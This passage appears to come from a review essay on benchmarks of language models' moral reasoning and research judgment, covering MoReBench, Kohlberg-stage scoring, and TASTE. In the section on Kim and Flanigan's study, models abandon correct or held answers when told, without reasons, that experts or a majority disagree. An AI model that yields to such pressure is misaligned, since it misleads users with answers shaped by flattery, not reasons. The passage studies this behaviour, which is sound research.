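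The length correction is severe enough to reverse rankings. A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters gets 20, while one that scores 50 with 2,000 characters gets 25. The uncorrected score rewards length and the corrected score penalizes it heavily, so the effect of model size depends on how much brevity should count. *MoReBench* also suggests that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Their written reasoning would then be a poor guide to how well they think, and for many commercial models researchers can see only a summary of it. Researchers also can't infer much from the scores about the advice users receive. The correlation between a model's reasoning score and its final-answer score was 0.21 without the length correction and 0.47 with it, and neither was statistically significant.

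Scores on the benchmark correlated only weakly with scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and with popularity among users (between −0.25 and 0.22). If this holds up, progress in subjects with checkable answers won't automatically improve moral reasoning. But with only 14 models, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce figures like these.

### Principled language at every size

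Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, measured models' moral reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. People at Stages 1 and 2 think about punishment and self-interest, those at Stages 3 and 4 about others' expectations and the law, and those at Stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and had other models assign each answer to a stage.

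The models gave Stage 5 or 6 answers 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people. Roughly half of people reason at Stage 4. Larger models scored slightly higher, but the rank correlation of 0.52 is borderline significant with so few models. When the researchers grouped the models into three sizes, size accounted for 5% of the variation in scores.

Even the lowest-scoring model averaged 5.00 out of 6, which left almost no room for improvement, so this result doesn't show that scale has little effect on reasoning. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which models have learned how principled people talk without learning to reason as they do. Higher-stage responses tended to use denser and more complex language, which fits their suspicion. Average scores also varied little across dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61. This fits too, though any test with such a low ceiling would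 produce similar scores.

The AI judges may also have mistaken style for substance, since developers train them to use the same kind of language. The three judges gave similar scores, but nobody compared those scores with human ratings. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward.

Some models also gave high-stage reasons for actions that the researchers classed as lower-stage. This mismatch was largest in mid-sized models and smallest in the largest models trained to reason, which would be an improvement. However, Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons rather than their choices, and someone at any stage can decide for or against stealing the drug in the Heinz dilemma, so it isn't clear that an action has a stage at all.

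### Yielding to pressure

A good reasoner should change its mind when it hears a good argument, not when somebody tells it that most people disagree. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from the ETHICS benchmark, each with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions with a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or a large majority favoured one of the answers. The note sometimes supported the benchmark's answer and sometimes the other one.

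One study measured how often models abandoned a correct answer under misleading pressure and how often they corrected a wrong one under helpful pressure. The ratio of the second rate to the first, called the "compliance asymmetry", is above 1 when models yield more readily to pressure toward the right answer. It averaged 1.58 on factual questions, where it rose with capability, and 1.04 on moral questions, where it stayed near 1 for every model.

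Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. But before any pressure, the models' answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about what chance would produce. If the benchmark's answers are unrelated to the models' own judgments, the labels "helpful" and "misleading" are arbitrary, and the asymmetry has to be close to 1.

Chance-level accuracy is also suspicious. People largely agree on the items in ETHICS, and GPT-3 did better than chance on it in 2020, but GPT-4o got 48.6% here. Even on items where at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, the models matched the benchmark only about 51% of the time. That could happen if they tended to choose the same option letter regardless of its content, or if the researchers introduced errors when converting the items into two-option questions.

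How often the models changed their answers is still informative. The table gives the rates under strongly worded pressure for the families with more than one size:

| Model | Factual, right to wrong | Factual, wrong to right | Moral, away from benchmark | Moral, towards benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.4% | 48.3% | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 20.8% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
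| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.1% | 60.6% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 42.4% | 41.6% | 67.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 67.9% | 71.1% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.6% | 22.3% | 36.0% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 29.3% | 21.7% | 43.4% | 44.5% |

Across all nine models, Kim and Flanigan found no relation between capability and yielding to misleading moral pressure. Within each family, though, larger models mostly changed their moral answers less often. The one exception is the smallest Llama model, which rarely changed its moral answers and may not have been following the questions. None of these models is recent, so newer ones might change their answers even less.

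When the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average rate at which they yielded to misleading moral pressure rose from 37% to 51%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 13% to 34%, and it reached 56% in a smaller test of pressure from experts when the model could reason at length. Telling models not to conform to outside opinion reduced the average to 16%, but made them equally resistant to helpful pressure.

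On a truly contested question, this test would have no right answer to score against. A model that reports what most people think should change its answer when it is shown that it misjudged the majority view, but a model that gives its own view perhaps shouldn't. Researchers could still check whether a model changes its answer more readily when given reasons than when told only who agrees, since that check doesn't require a correct answer.

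### Judging research proposals

As in ethics, experts disagree about which research proposals are good, and no program can check the answer. To build a benchmark of research judgment, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because a researcher had misread a proposal.

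Baig and colleagues raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68% through discussion and by keeping only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement on the benchmark is high partly because it leaves out contested cases, as ETHICS does.

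Even on these 92 clearer pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite only 60% of the time (guessing would get 50%). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic tasks. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are all among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

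Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to rank the models. The results show no sign of the rapid progress seen on tasks with checkable answers, but Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

Training a model on many relevant judgments may work better than waiting for models to improve in general. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained to judge research ideas using citations as a signal of their impact. Its judgments improved with more data and a larger model, and carried over to later papers and to fields it hadn't trained on. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but they are plentiful, and counting them doesn't require agreement about what makes research good.
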